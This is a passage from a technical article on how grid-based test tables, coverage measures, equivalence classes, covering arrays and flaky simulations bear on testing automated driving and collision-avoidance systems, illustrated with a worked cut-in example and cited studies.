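If a row passes with margin m, the margin at a distance r from it is at least m − L·r. This bound is zero or more when r ≤ m/L, so the one test clears every point within m/L of the row.

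For the sound vehicle in the cut-in example, the margin is m = g − d − d²/12. At d = 10 and g = 20, the margin is 20 − 18.33 = 1.67 m. Each metre of gap changes the margin by exactly 1 m, so at d = 10 the row clears gaps down to 18.33 m, which is the true limit. As the speed difference increases, the margin falls by 1 + d/6 metres per m/s, which is at most 3.5 in the tested range. The row therefore clears speed differences up to 10 + 1.67/3.5 = 10.48 m/s at a gap of 20 m. The true limit is 10.61 m/s, only about 0.1 m/s higher.

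When both parameters change, the row clears all points with

|change in g| + 3.5 × |change in d| ≤ 1.67.

This is a diamond with an area of about 1.6. The row is supposed to represent a cell with an area of 50, so the passed test covers about 3% of that cell.

Rows with large margins clear far more cases. At g = 60, the sound car passes with 52.9 m to spare at d = 5, 41.7 m at d = 10 and 26.25 m at d = 15. Those three rows clear 81% of the rectangle. A collision is unavoidable in another 12%, which leaves about 7% undecided. The remaining 15 rows clear nothing further. If the rule holds, most of the table is redundant, and the most informative tests are ones that look trivially easy.

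The defective car passes the same three rows with the same margins, so the calculation would wrongly clear about 87% of the strip. The rule does not apply to this car because its margin jumps from +3.7 m to −4.3 m as the gap reaches 22 m at d = 10, and no finite L allows for a jump. The tester also can't get L from the table, because the largest change between tested rows gives only a lower bound on L. L has to come from knowledge of the system, such as the braking physics used here.

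Given L, the tester can work out the step size. The corner of a cell is half a step away from the row at its centre in each direction, so the margin there can be lower by up to

1 × h_g/2 + 3.5 × h_d/2,

where h_g and h_d are the steps for the gap and the speed difference. With steps of 10 m and 5 m/s this comes to 13.75 m. For a row with only 2 m of margin to clear its whole cell, steps of 2 m and 0.5 m/s would be enough, which means 26 × 31 = 806 rows. No finite grid clears everything, however, because the margin shrinks to zero at the border of the unavoidable collisions.

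Researchers in formal verification use the same reasoning. According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), Lipschitz continuity combined with finitely many samples on a grid can guarantee that no violation occurs anywhere, but collecting the data requires restarting the system many times.

In *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017) prove a weaker result that needs only continuity, not a known L. If failing cases fill a neighbourhood of some size and the search keeps entering new cells, it will find a failure when the cells are smaller than a certain size. The tester cannot get that size from the proof, because it depends on the failure being sought.

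### Measuring the untested gaps

A tester who can't justify a value of L can still measure how much space the rows leave empty. One measure is dispersion, where lower is better. *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a tool for driving simulations, defines it as the volume of the largest box that contains no test and has sides parallel to the axes, after scaling every parameter to run from 0 to 1.

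The 18-row cut-in table has a dispersion of 1/3. Three empty boxes tie for the largest, with speed differences between 0 and 5, 5 and 10, and 10 and 15 m/s. Each contains all gaps from 10 to 60 m and fills a third of the rectangle. Adding more gaps, whether the table grows to 33 rows, 63 rows or more, leaves the dispersion at 1/3 because the table still tests only three speed differences. Cell coverage does not reveal this lack of improvement.

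Grids generally do badly on this measure. If a grid has ten evenly spaced values per parameter, including both ends, the empty box between any two neighbouring values of one parameter fills 1/9 of the space. This holds for 100 rows in two dimensions and for 100,000 rows in five. Majumdar and colleagues instead use Halton sequences, which are fixed lists of points designed to spread out evenly. The largest empty box then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N as the number of tests N grows.

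One study compared Halton points with random ones on a simulated car that was controlled by a neural network and had to avoid a pedestrian stepping onto the road. The two parameters were the pedestrian's speed and the car's distance when the pedestrian set off. With 100 tests each, the dispersion was 0.041 for Halton points and 0.092 for random ones. A 10 × 10 grid would have had a dispersion of 0.11. The car failed 10 of the Halton tests and 7 of the random ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

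Low dispersion helps most in finding defects that depend on one parameter alone. The 18-row grid includes only six different gaps, whereas 18 scattered rows could include 18, less than 3 m apart, so at least one would fall in the handover band. But that row would also need the right speed difference to expose the cut-in defect, and scattering the rows helps little with that. If 18 rows were spread over the rectangle, about 0.19 of them would fall in the strip on average, close to the 16% chance for the shifted grid.

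Discrepancy measures how unevenly the tests are spread. The most common version, star discrepancy, is the largest difference between a box's share of the tests and its share of the volume, among all boxes that start at the lower corner of the parameter space. In the cut-in table, speed differences below 5 m/s make up a third of the rectangle and contain no rows, so the discrepancy is at least 0.33. Unlike dispersion, discrepancy is also affected by crowding. Adding 100 rows in one corner doesn't change the largest empty box elsewhere, but it makes the distribution less even.

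Neither measure accounts for how the system behaved. An empty box in a region where the car has 50 m to spare counts as much as one next to a collision. Even a well-spread set of tests can miss a defect smaller than the largest empty box.

### Completeness in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has asked for something close to complete coverage in its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2*, which gives guidance for machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them. Stefani and colleagues quote one of its anticipated means of compliance, which calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with the necessary completeness and representativeness. The concept paper does not specify how to show this. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also notes that EASA sets objectives but that no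 regulatory guidelines exist on the tools and methods for meeting them. According to Stefani and colleagues, an earlier report by EASA and Collins Aerospace divided the ODD into subspaces but did not specify their size, and judged by eye whether the data filled them.

The April 2026 study by Stefani and colleagues tries to turn the demand into a number. Its example is VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Five variables describe its situation:

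| Variable | Range | Cells in the full count | Cells after fixing two variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude difference | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | nine possibilities | 9 | 1 |
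| Product | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The researchers then removed cells that they considered irrelevant. One constraint uses the aircraft's maximum vertical speed of 3,200 ft/min. With t minutes left until closest approach, two aircraft can come dangerously close only if their altitudes differ by at most 100 + 3,200·t feet. With 10 s left, the limit is 633 ft, so all cells with larger differences are removed. With about 26 s or more left, the limit exceeds 1,500 ft and removes nothing. The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together they cut the number of cells by 60.2%, from 192,000 to 76,416.

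Finally, the researchers checked 1.97 million data points from their earlier simulations against the cells. The data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells in the larger set (3.36%), with an average of about 300 data points per occupied cell, and 2,001 of the 76,416 in the reduced set (2.62%). Such low coverage is unsurprising because the earlier simulations had other purposes. The check is useful because it lists the missing combinations, 74,415 of them in the reduced set, which a tester can convert back into altitudes, speeds and times and then simulate.

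This improves on judging by eye, and the percentage is meaningful because the cells do not depend on the tests. The percentage still depends heavily on the scale, however. Adimoolam and colleagues measure "cell occupancy" as the logarithm of the number of occupied cells divided by the logarithm of the total number of cells, to keep the figures manageable in high dimensions. On that scale, 2,001 occupied cells out of 76,416 comes to 68%, although only 2.6% of the cells are occupied.

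Stefani and colleagues state that their 60% reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations, but they had already cut 99.7% of the combinations by fixing two variables. They assumed that the other aircraft always flies level, and they disregarded the previous advice. Testing the 76,416 cells would therefore miss a defect that appears only when the other aircraft climbs or only after certain earlier advice.

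Removing diverging encounters is questionable too. Suppose the other aircraft is 300 ft above and the pilot's aircraft is descending, with 40 s to go. If the system wrongly advised a climb, the pilot's aircraft would reach the other's altitude in 12 s at 1,500 ft/min. The encounter is harmless only if the system gives sensible advice, which is what the test should establish. The constraint based on maximum vertical speed avoids this weakness because it allows for the worst manoeuvre the aircraft can fly.

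Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. A cell counts as covered once a single data point falls in it, whether or not the system behaved correctly there. They cite a model from software testing in which a test reveals a fault only if it executes the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches an output. They say that covering a cell meets only the first condition. With coarse cells, it may not meet even that one. For example, the cut-in row at d = 10, g = 20 covers the strip's cell without triggering the sensor handover.

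### Steps in time

Time also needs a step size if a scenario includes the vehicles' movements and not just their starting positions. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, October 2026), also from DLR, examines how this step affects automatically generated scenarios. The study's software takes a description such as "two cars overtake each other" and uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions, to calculate positions, speeds and accelerations at each time step.

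Researchers generated 500 scenarios, each 24 s long, with each of five time steps (1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3 s) for two types of situation: a cyclist crossing from behind parked cars, and two cars overtaking each other. They then measured how much the scenarios in each collection differed from one another. Medium steps gave the most varied collection in some cases and finer steps did in others. Combining 100 scenarios from each step was a robust choice and occasionally matched the best single step.

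Smaller steps require more computation, since a 24 s scenario has 24 time steps at 1 s but 12 at 2 s. The experiment covers just two types of situation, and it measures variety, which may or may not help find more failures. It is reasonable evidence against using one time step for a whole catalogue of scenarios, but it does not identify a better step for any particular test.

The solver found no valid overtaking scenario with a 3 s step. It found one within 24 s with smaller steps, so the manoeuvre is possible, but 3 s steps are too coarse to describe it. The cut-in is even shorter. At d = 10, reacting and braking take 1.0 + 1.67 = 2.67 s, so the whole response can fit between two time points. A tester who took "no solution" to mean "physically impossible" would delete a possible scenario from the table.

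## Checking whether neighbouring cases behave alike

A row can represent its cell only if all the cases in that cell pass or fail together (pass(x) = pass(y) for any two points x and y in the cell). Testers call a set of cases with this property an equivalence class. ISO TR 4804, a safety guideline for automated driving, mentions equivalence classes as a way to avoid excessive testing. But it doesn't define them mathematically, as Cheng and Yan (2021) point out in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) says it is generally unclear whether the results of two similar concrete scenarios also hold for the scenarios between them.

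In the cut-in example, the assumption fails even for a defect-free car. The row at d = 10, g = 20 passes, but in 38% of its cell a collision is unavoidable. A better pass criterion counts a run as a failure only if the car has a collision that a defect-free car would have avoided. Under this criterion, the defect-free car passes everywhere in the cell, while the car with the original handover defect fails in 16% of it.

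### When one pass is enough

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart asked when testing can prove that a program has no errors. Their answer concerns the rule for choosing the tests, called a test criterion. One such rule, "Pick one point from each cell", allows infinitely many different test sets.

- A criterion is reliable if all the test sets it allows lead to the same verdict. Either every set passes completely, or every set contains a failure.
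- A criterion is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one allowed test set exposes it.

If a criterion is both reliable and valid, passing any one test set it allows proves the program correct. If the program still had an error, validity means it would fail some allowed test set, and reliability means it would then fail all of them, including the one it passed.

A rule for choosing tests can easily have one property without the other. The rule "run these 18 rows" allows only one test set, so it is automatically reliable, but it is not valid for the defective car because that set passes. The rule "pick one point from each cell" is valid because some choices include a point in the strip where the defect causes crashes, but it is not reliable because most choices miss the strip.

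Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, showed that every criterion is reliable, valid or both. If a criterion is not valid, all its test sets pass, so their results agree and the criterion is reliable. Reliability alone is therefore of little use. They also objected that both properties depend on the errors in the program, so fixing one error can make a criterion unreliable or invalid for the errors that remain.

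They instead proposed the revealing subdomain, a set of inputs in which either every input fails or none does, so if one input passes, they all do. A tester who lets one row represent a cell assumes that the cell is a revealing subdomain.

To prove this for a cell, the tester would have to know that either no point in it fails or every point does, which is what the test was supposed to find out. Weyuker and Ostrand avoided this problem by considering particular kinds of error. If the only possible fault were a total loss of braking, the cell around d = 5, g = 20 would be revealing, because the car would crash from every point in it. For the handover defect, a revealing cell would have to follow the edges of the strip, and the tester can draw those edges only after finding the defect.

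Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, require only that two test sets with the same coverage get similar scores. This weaker requirement is more realistic, but it can hide a rare failure. With one point in each of the 18 cells, one test set might pass completely and another might include a crash in the strip, yet their pass rates would differ by only 1 in 18.

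### A jump inside a cell

The Lipschitz rule for extending a pass to nearby points fails for the defective car, because at d = 10 its safety margin suddenly drops by 8 m when the gap reaches 22 m. If the reaction time instead rose gradually, from 1.0 to 1.8 s over 10 cm of gap, the rule would apply, but its constant L would be about 80. The row at d = 10, g = 20 has a margin of 1.67 m, so the rule would extend its pass by only about 2 cm of gap on either side.

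The crash at 24 m after a pass at 20 m also breaks a more basic expectation, that a larger gap is easier.

### Hard cases and milder ones

In July 2025, Li, Sifakis and colleagues examined whether real driving software meets this expectation in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They call an autopilot rational if passing a hard test implies that it also passes every milder one. One case is milder than another if every safe way of driving in the harder case is also safe in the milder one. In the cut-in, a case becomes milder when the gap grows or the speed difference shrinks.

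If the car were known to be rational, the pass at d = 10, g = 20 would clear every case with a gap of at least 20 m and a speed difference of at most 10 m/s. Together with the passes at d = 5, g = 10 and d = 15, g = 40, it would clear 73% of the rectangle, and the other 11 passes would add nothing. These three are the hardest cases the car passed, whereas under the Lipschitz rule the easiest passes cleared the most. For the defective car, however, assuming rationality would wrongly clear about 31% of the strip.

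The team's 2024 method relied on rationality, a property the 2024 paper describes as necessary for any well-designed autopilot. The 2025 paper reports how often eight open autopilots violated it. Four of them (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) are modular, with separate software for tasks such as perception and planning. The other four (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) are end-to-end AI systems, in which a trained network handles most of the steps from sensor data to driving.

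In each test, the car had to cross or join the path of a vehicle with priority. There were four types of scenario: merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, and crossing an intersection with yield signs or with traffic lights. The other vehicle approached at the speed limit, and a third vehicle stood still beyond the point where the paths met. The car could wait or go. Going was safe only if two conditions held:

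distance of the arriving vehicle ≥ car's time to the meeting point × speed limit

distance of the standing vehicle ≥ car's braking distance from its speed at the meeting point

The researchers estimated these limits from each autopilot's acceleration and braking, and varied the two distances around them. If a rational autopilot passes with one pair of distances, it must also pass when either or both are larger.

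| Autopilot | Failed a milder case after passing a harder one | Highest failure rate at the switch from waiting to going | Scenario types failed from every tested start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo | 3.9% (lane change) | 55.4% | 0 |
| Autoware | none | 61.2% | 1 |
| Carla | none | 47.5% | 0 |
| LGSVL | none | 58.1% | 1 |
| InterFuser | 1.7% (merge), 3.8% (lane change) | 65.5% | 0 |
| MILE | 7.3% (traffic lights) | 60.3% | 1 |
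| Transfuser | 4.2% (merge) | 71.5% | 2 |
| LMDrive | 4.9% (merge) | 2.5% | 3 |

Five of the eight autopilots violated rationality, including all four end-to-end systems. Apollo also waited needlessly in 12.7% of the merge tests. Li and colleagues count this as irrational too, though it is not dangerous.

The word "none" in the table is weak evidence that the other three autopilots are rational. An autopilot can break the rule only after passing a harder case, and Autoware never changed lanes. LMDrive broke the rule in the only type of scenario where it could.

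Failures at the switch from waiting to going were far more common than irrational failures. The percentages are shares of the test cases, which the researchers placed near the limit, so they are not crash rates for real traffic. A tester can find the switching failures by testing close to the limit. The irrational failures are worse for a test table because they lie among cases the tester would have considered cleared.

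Some changes to a test case should not affect how the system behaves. In one merge test, LMDrive correctly pulled out ahead of a vehicle 35 m from the merge point. When the researchers added a second vehicle behind the first, 45 m from the merge point, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Li and colleagues also report from their earlier work that autopilots can pass a test and then fail it when the whole scene is rotated on the map, with all distances and speeds unchanged. Few test tables have a parameter for compass direction, so both versions would fall in the same cell.

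### Starting in the middle of a manoeuvre

Li and colleagues examined a second property, determinacy. An autopilot is determinate if passing a manoeuvre implies that it would also pass when started from any state along the way. (Determinism means instead that a given situation has only one possible outcome.) For example, if a car brakes safely from 30 m/s, a tester would like to conclude that it also brakes safely from 27.5 m/s with the distance that remained when it had slowed to that speed.

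This works for constant braking. At 6 m/s², a car needs 75 m to stop from 30 m/s. It covers 12 m while slowing to 27.5 m/s and another 63 m before stopping, the same distance it needs in a new test starting at 27.5 m/s. But Apollo needed 26.0 m more when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s, and Autoware needed 22.1 m more.

All eight autopilots failed this check for acceleration, and all but LGSVL failed it for braking. In one test, Carla started at 5.0 m/s, 11.05 m from the meeting point, and got through safely. After 2.7 m it was travelling at 6.3 m/s. A second test started from that same position and speed, with the arriving vehicle where it had been at that moment. This time Carla accelerated less and collided with it.

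These violations are not necessarily software defects. Even the sound car in the cut-in example isn't determinate if gap and speed difference are the only parameters. When it starts from d = 10, g = 20, the gap shrinks to 10 m during its 1.0 s reaction time, then the car brakes and stops closing in with 1.67 m left. A new test that starts at d = 10, g = 10 ends in a crash because the reaction time starts again. The missing parameter is how long ago the car noticed the danger.

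Something similar could explain much of the braking result. At 27.5 m/s, a car covers Apollo's extra 26.0 m in 0.95 s and Autoware's extra 22.1 m in 0.80 s, so a start-up delay of less than a second would account for either distance. That would make the result less alarming as evidence about the two autopilots, but testers would still have the same problem, because a run that starts at a gap of 40 m and passes through 20 m does not replace a test that starts at 20 m.

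Li and colleagues conclude that strong enough guarantees are impossible with current methods, and recommend designing autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start. To make an autopilot determinate, they suggest calculating every step from the current state with one fixed function. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end AI system.

If both properties hold and the car's acceleration and braking change monotonically with speed, a few tests could replace tests across a whole range of starting speeds. The car needs the most time before the arriving vehicle gets there when it starts at the lowest speed, and the most room to stop when it starts at the highest. Distances large enough for both ends of a speed interval are therefore large enough for every speed in between. This method leaves some solvable cases uncovered, but shorter intervals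 reduce their number.

The experiments used open autopilots, so they do not show that commercial robotaxis have the same problems. They are still good evidence that a manufacturer that relies on these properties should have to demonstrate them for its own system.

### Grids and neural networks

*The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks* (Mori, Liang and colleagues, 2022) formalises and evaluates discretisation for driving functions that contain neural networks, and concludes that discrete scenarios are inadequate for assessing them. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Schütt, Otten and Sax, 2023) cites it as demonstrating that a grid can miss scenarios more critical than any it includes.

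The cut-in table has this problem. The defective car's smallest margin is 1.67 m among the rows where a collision is avoidable, but its worst margin in the strip is about −9.9 m, at a gap just under 25 m and a speed difference of about 12.3 m/s.

A tester might try to catch this by making the grid finer until the smallest margin stops changing much. With gap steps of 10, 5 and 2.5 m, the smallest margin is 1.67, 1.25 and −3.83 m. A tester who compared only the first two grids would see a small change and might stop before finding the negative margin.

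Neural networks make this kind of surprise more likely. The braking formula relates the results for neighbouring gaps, but no comparable formula relates a network's outputs for two slightly different camera images. Researchers can even search for adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an input that alter the output.

### Splitting a cell after a contradiction

Cheng and Yan accept that testers will keep using equivalence classes without proof. They use the term "believed equivalence" for when experts believe the cases in a class behave alike and no test so far has contradicted that belief.

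The method sorts every input by several categories. For software that detects vehicles ahead, these might be time of day (day or night) and whether there is a vehicle in front. Two tests are in the same class if they have the same value in every category, and all tests in a class must get the same verdict. A table with one row per class always meets this condition, because no class contains two tests whose verdicts could differ. The 18-row cut-in table relies on the assumption that tests in the same class behave alike, but provides no evidence for it.

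When a new test contradicts the others in its class, the developers either correct the software or divide the class. Cheng and Yan's example is a white truck that the software fails to detect in heavy snow. The tester could add a category for snow, or split "vehicle in front" into white vehicles and others. A split must separate the new test from those it contradicts, which a new category does by definition. Neither change helps the software detect the truck, so the new class still contains a failure that someone has to deal with.

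In the cut-in, a crash at a speed difference of 10 m/s and a gap of 24 m would contradict the pass at the same speed difference and a gap of 20 m. Splitting the cell at a speed difference of 11 m/s would be useless because it would not separate the two tests. Any split at a gap between 20 and 24 m would separate them and meet Cheng and Yan's condition, even one at 23 m, which would leave part of the strip in the "passing" class. Even the right splits, at 22 and 25 m, leave a class in which the car fails in only 53% of cases, so another test in that class could again give a contradictory result.

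The tester can locate the boundary more precisely by running more tests between the two points. A test at 22 m crashes, and tests at 21, 21.5 and 21.75 m pass, so four runs place the boundary within 25 cm. Cheng and Yan propose a related search for neural networks, which changes the new input step by step towards nearby existing tests so that the new class doesn't consist of a single point.

Splitting classes makes the table larger. With 50 categories of two values each, covering every combination takes 2⁵⁰ tests, or about 10¹⁵. If the table only has to include every pair of values (2-way coverage), it needs at most 4,900 tests, and splitting one value into two adds at most 49 × 2 = 98. That is manageable, but 2-way coverage leaves most classes untested.

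### When the same test gives different results

The discussion so far has assumed that each point has one fixed result. In practice, the same test can pass in one run and fail in the next, which software engineers call flakiness. Different results within a cell may therefore come from the simulator rather than the car.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that repeated runs in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, varied significantly even with the same starting conditions and sequence of events. Heavy load on the computer and collisions between vehicles were major contributors. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) adds timing problems between the simulator and the driving software as a possible cause, and notes that the same test can give different results in different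 simulators.

Estimates of how common flakiness is vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which one third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failed test.

The definition matters because small variations change the verdict only near the pass threshold. At d = 10, changing the reaction time by 0.1 s changes the margin by 1 m. The row at g = 20 still passes with 0.67 m to spare after a 0.1 s delay, but a 0.2 s delay would cause a crash. The row at g = 60 has a margin of more than 40 m and would pass either way.

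Repeated runs of the same test can differ even when the simulator is deterministic. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes an elevator system with a deterministic simulation, but the software that assigns the elevators uses a randomised search and can make different decisions each time. A tester could fix the random numbers to make every run identical. This helps with debugging, but it tests only one of the many ways the system might behave.

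It can take many repeated runs to reveal flakiness. If a row fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs 29 runs if p = 0.1 and 299 runs if p = 0.01. Repeating all 18 rows 29 times would take 522 runs.

The formula assumes that the runs don't influence one another. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes random flakiness from flakiness caused by something left over from earlier runs, and suggests the turning point test to tell them apart. A turning point is a value higher or lower than both its neighbours. In a series of n independent measurements, the expected number is 2(n − 2)/3, which is 12 for 20 runs. If 20 repeated runs gave only five turning points in the safety margin, the margin was probably drifting, perhaps because the simulator slowed down over time. The remedy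 is to start every run from exactly the same state.

Researchers often discard flaky tests, as the 2022 study on test selection did. This makes a dataset cleaner but can remove the best evidence of a defect. The defective car reacts normally at a gap of exactly 25 m, so the row at d = 10, g = 25 passes. If the simulator sometimes started with a gap of 24.98 m instead, the car would crash in those runs. A tester who discarded this row as flaky would lose the only row in the 5 m grid that came close to the defect.

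Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, keeps such information by learning readable rules from many test results. The rules describe which inputs lead to passes or failures, and flaky results in the data had little effect on them. If a rule for the cut-in placed the failures at gaps of 22 to 25 m, the tester would know where to divide the cell.

### Checks inside the cells

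The tester should start by running the existing rows several times, especially those with small margins. Otherwise, the tester cannot tell whether two different results in a cell come from different gaps or from chance.

The next check is to add random points inside the cells. In the cell around d = 10, g = 20, a random point has a 16% chance of landing in the strip and causing a crash. With 18 points, the chance of at least one crash is 96%. A single crash disproves the equivalence if a repeated run confirms it. If all 18 points pass, the share of the cell in which the car fails is probably below about 15%, so a failure region nearly as large as the strip could still exist.

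The same runs are more likely to expose the defect if the tester measures the margin and compares it with the braking formula's prediction. In the handover band, the defective car's margin is 6 to 10 m smaller than predicted, even where the car avoids a crash. With this comparison, a random point in this cell has a 26% chance of exposing the defect, and 10 points are enough for a 95% chance.

To test for monotonic behaviour, the tester changes one parameter in the direction that should make the case easier and looks for a pass followed by a failure. At d = 10, testing every whole metre of gap from 19 to 30 m takes 12 runs, and the car crashes at 22, 23 and 24 m. Here too, the margin can reveal a defect without a crash. At d = 5, the car keeps 12.9 m of its gap when it starts from 20 m but only 11.4 m when it starts from 22.5 m, although a larger starting gap should never leave it with less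 room.

This check works only if changing a parameter in one direction makes the case easier. Schütt and colleagues simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian, hidden from view for part of the time, crossed the road. In about 400 runs, they varied the car's starting position, the pedestrian's waiting time and the speed of another car. The other car's speed hardly mattered. The dangerous cases formed a diagonal band, with the pedestrian crossing first on one side and the car going first on the other. As the waiting time increases, such a scenario can go from safe to dangerous and back to safe without any defect in the software. Schütt and colleagues therefore grouped the runs by how the vehicles moved or how the danger developed, rather than by how close their parameters were. A tester could use such groups to check each side of the band separately, because the case gets steadily easier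 with a shorter wait where the pedestrian crosses first, and with a longer wait where the car does.

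## Placing a limited number of tests

Suppose the tester thinks that weather, light and the type of the other vehicle might matter, and adds two values for each to the cut-in table (dry or rain, day or night, car or truck). The full table grows from 18 rows to 144. If the tester can do only a few dozen runs, they must leave out most of these rows.

The tester can keep a subset of the tests that still contains every combination of a few values, draw values at random, or use the results so far to decide where to test next. Published comparisons differ on which method works best, partly because some count failures and others measure how widely the failures are spread.

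### Covering every pair of values

The three new parameters have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Four rows are enough to include every pair of values:

| Weather | Light | Other vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dry | day | car |
| dry | night | truck |
| rain | day | truck |
| rain | night | car |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations of values. Such a list is a covering array of strength 2, and testing with it is called pairwise or 2-way testing. More generally, *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a covering array of strength t as a set of rows in which every valid combination of values of any t parameters appears at least once. Its example has three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. A constraint rules out two of the 36 combinations, and nine rows cover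 every pair that occurs in the other 34.

However, the four rows above omit half of the full combinations, including rain at night behind a truck. A car that fails only in that combination would pass all four tests.

For the cut-in, 18 rows can cover every pair of values for any two of the five parameters. At least 18 are needed because each combination of gap and speed difference must have its own row. The tester can vary weather, light and vehicle type across those same rows, so these three parameters require no extra runs.

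The savings grow with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Any two parameters have 25 combinations of values, and each row contains only one of these, so a pairwise array needs at least 25 rows. An array of strength 3 needs at least 125 rows, and an array of strength 6 needs at least 15,625.

Real arrays are often somewhat larger than the minimum. With exactly 25 rows, each pair of values could occur only once, so no two rows could agree in more than one column. In each column, the first row shares its value with four other rows, and these four must be different for every column. The 24 other rows are therefore enough for at most six columns, so ten parameters need more than 25 rows.

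Pairwise testing also makes smaller steps cheaper. Halving every step roughly quadruples the minimum number of rows, however many parameters there are.

### How many parameters a failure needs

The case for covering arrays rests on the empirical premise that most faults depend on only a few parameters. Qin and colleagues cite analyses of fault reports in which testing all pairs would have detected over 70% of the faults, and testing all triples about 90%. Another study found that testing all 6-way combinations was enough for nearly all faults. The US standards agency NIST extends the premise to self-driving cars. Its web page *Autonomous Systems* recommends testing all 5-way to 7-way combinations for high assurance. It gives the example of a car's fatal crash in autonomous mode, which required four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

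The evidence comes mostly from ordinary software, whose parameters tend to have a few distinct values, such as the choice of browser. Gaps and speeds are continuous, and the premise does not limit how narrow a failure region can be. The 18-row table covers every pair of its values but still misses the original cut-in defect, which depends on only two parameters.

With gap steps of 2.5 m, the array's strength does matter. The rain-dependent version of the defect occurs only at a certain gap and speed difference in rain. For 21 gaps, three speed differences and two kinds of weather, a pairwise array can have as few as 63 rows. In an array of that size, the combination of 22.5 m and 10 m/s appears only once, and that row may specify dry weather. An array of strength 3 needs at least 126 rows but must include this combination in rain.

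The number of factors also depends on how the author describes the situation. If a table had a parameter for the contrast between the truck and the sky, two of NIST's four factors would become one.

Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test suites on eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a suite covered was a valid predictor of fault detection. This supports t-way coverage as a measure for conventional programs, but nobody has established which strength t is enough for driving functions.

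### A score of 100% without the combinations

Some coverage scores ignore combinations altogether. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a Scenario Coverage Index. For each parameter, they divide the number of values tested by the number of values defined, and then average the results (with optional weights). Their scenarios have five parameters:

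| Parameter | Range | Values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the tested car | 20–50 km/h | 7 |
| Speed of the pedestrian or cyclist | 0.5–2.5 m/s | 5 |
| Approach angle | 30–100° | 8 |
| Initial distance | 10–50 m | 9 |
| Time of appearance | 0–5 s | 6 |

The parameter values can be combined in 15,120 ways. Chandra Shekar and Arab ran 1,024 tests in the CARLA simulator, using every value of every parameter at least once, and obtained an index of 1.0, which they call "100% parameter space coverage". But 1,024 tests can include at most 6.8% of the combinations. Nine tests could also have produced an index of 1.0, because no parameter has more than nine values. Those nine might, for example, always pair the highest car speeds with the longest distances.

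The paper also reports that the tests included 87% of the "critical" combinations, such as a high speed with little time to collision. This figure is more informative, but 1,024 tests can cover 87% of at most 1,177 combinations, so the authors must have classed fewer than 8% of the grid as critical.

A covering array for these five parameters needs at least 72 rows to include every pair of values, and a known construction includes every triple in 729 rows. Chandra Shekar and Arab could therefore have covered every triple with their 1,024 runs.

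*WM-Cov* (2026), a coverage measure for driving simulations, includes pairs of parameters because failures often come from interactions between context and behaviour. Its score is a weighted average of single-parameter coverage and coverage of selected pairs. A tester should report the two figures separately, because the average can hide poor coverage of pairs. With equal weights, for example, 100% for single parameters and 40% for pairs gives a score of 70%.

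### Pairs, triples and search on an emergency brake

*An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on two prototypes of an automatic emergency braking system. The simulated scenarios were based on the protocols of the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP and had up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. The researchers distinguished five types of crash: a collision with the vehicle ahead, and a frontal or side collision with each pedestrian.

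The researchers used two covering arrays, random tests, and a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm first runs 40 random scenarios. It then favours those with the shortest time to collision, swaps parts between them and changes some values at random, and repeats this for five generations. Six such runs made up one test set. The researchers produced ten test sets with the genetic algorithm and ten with random testing.

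| Method | Tests per set | Crashes, system 1 (average) | Crash types found, system 1 | Crashes, system 2 (average) | Crash types found, system 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength 2 | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
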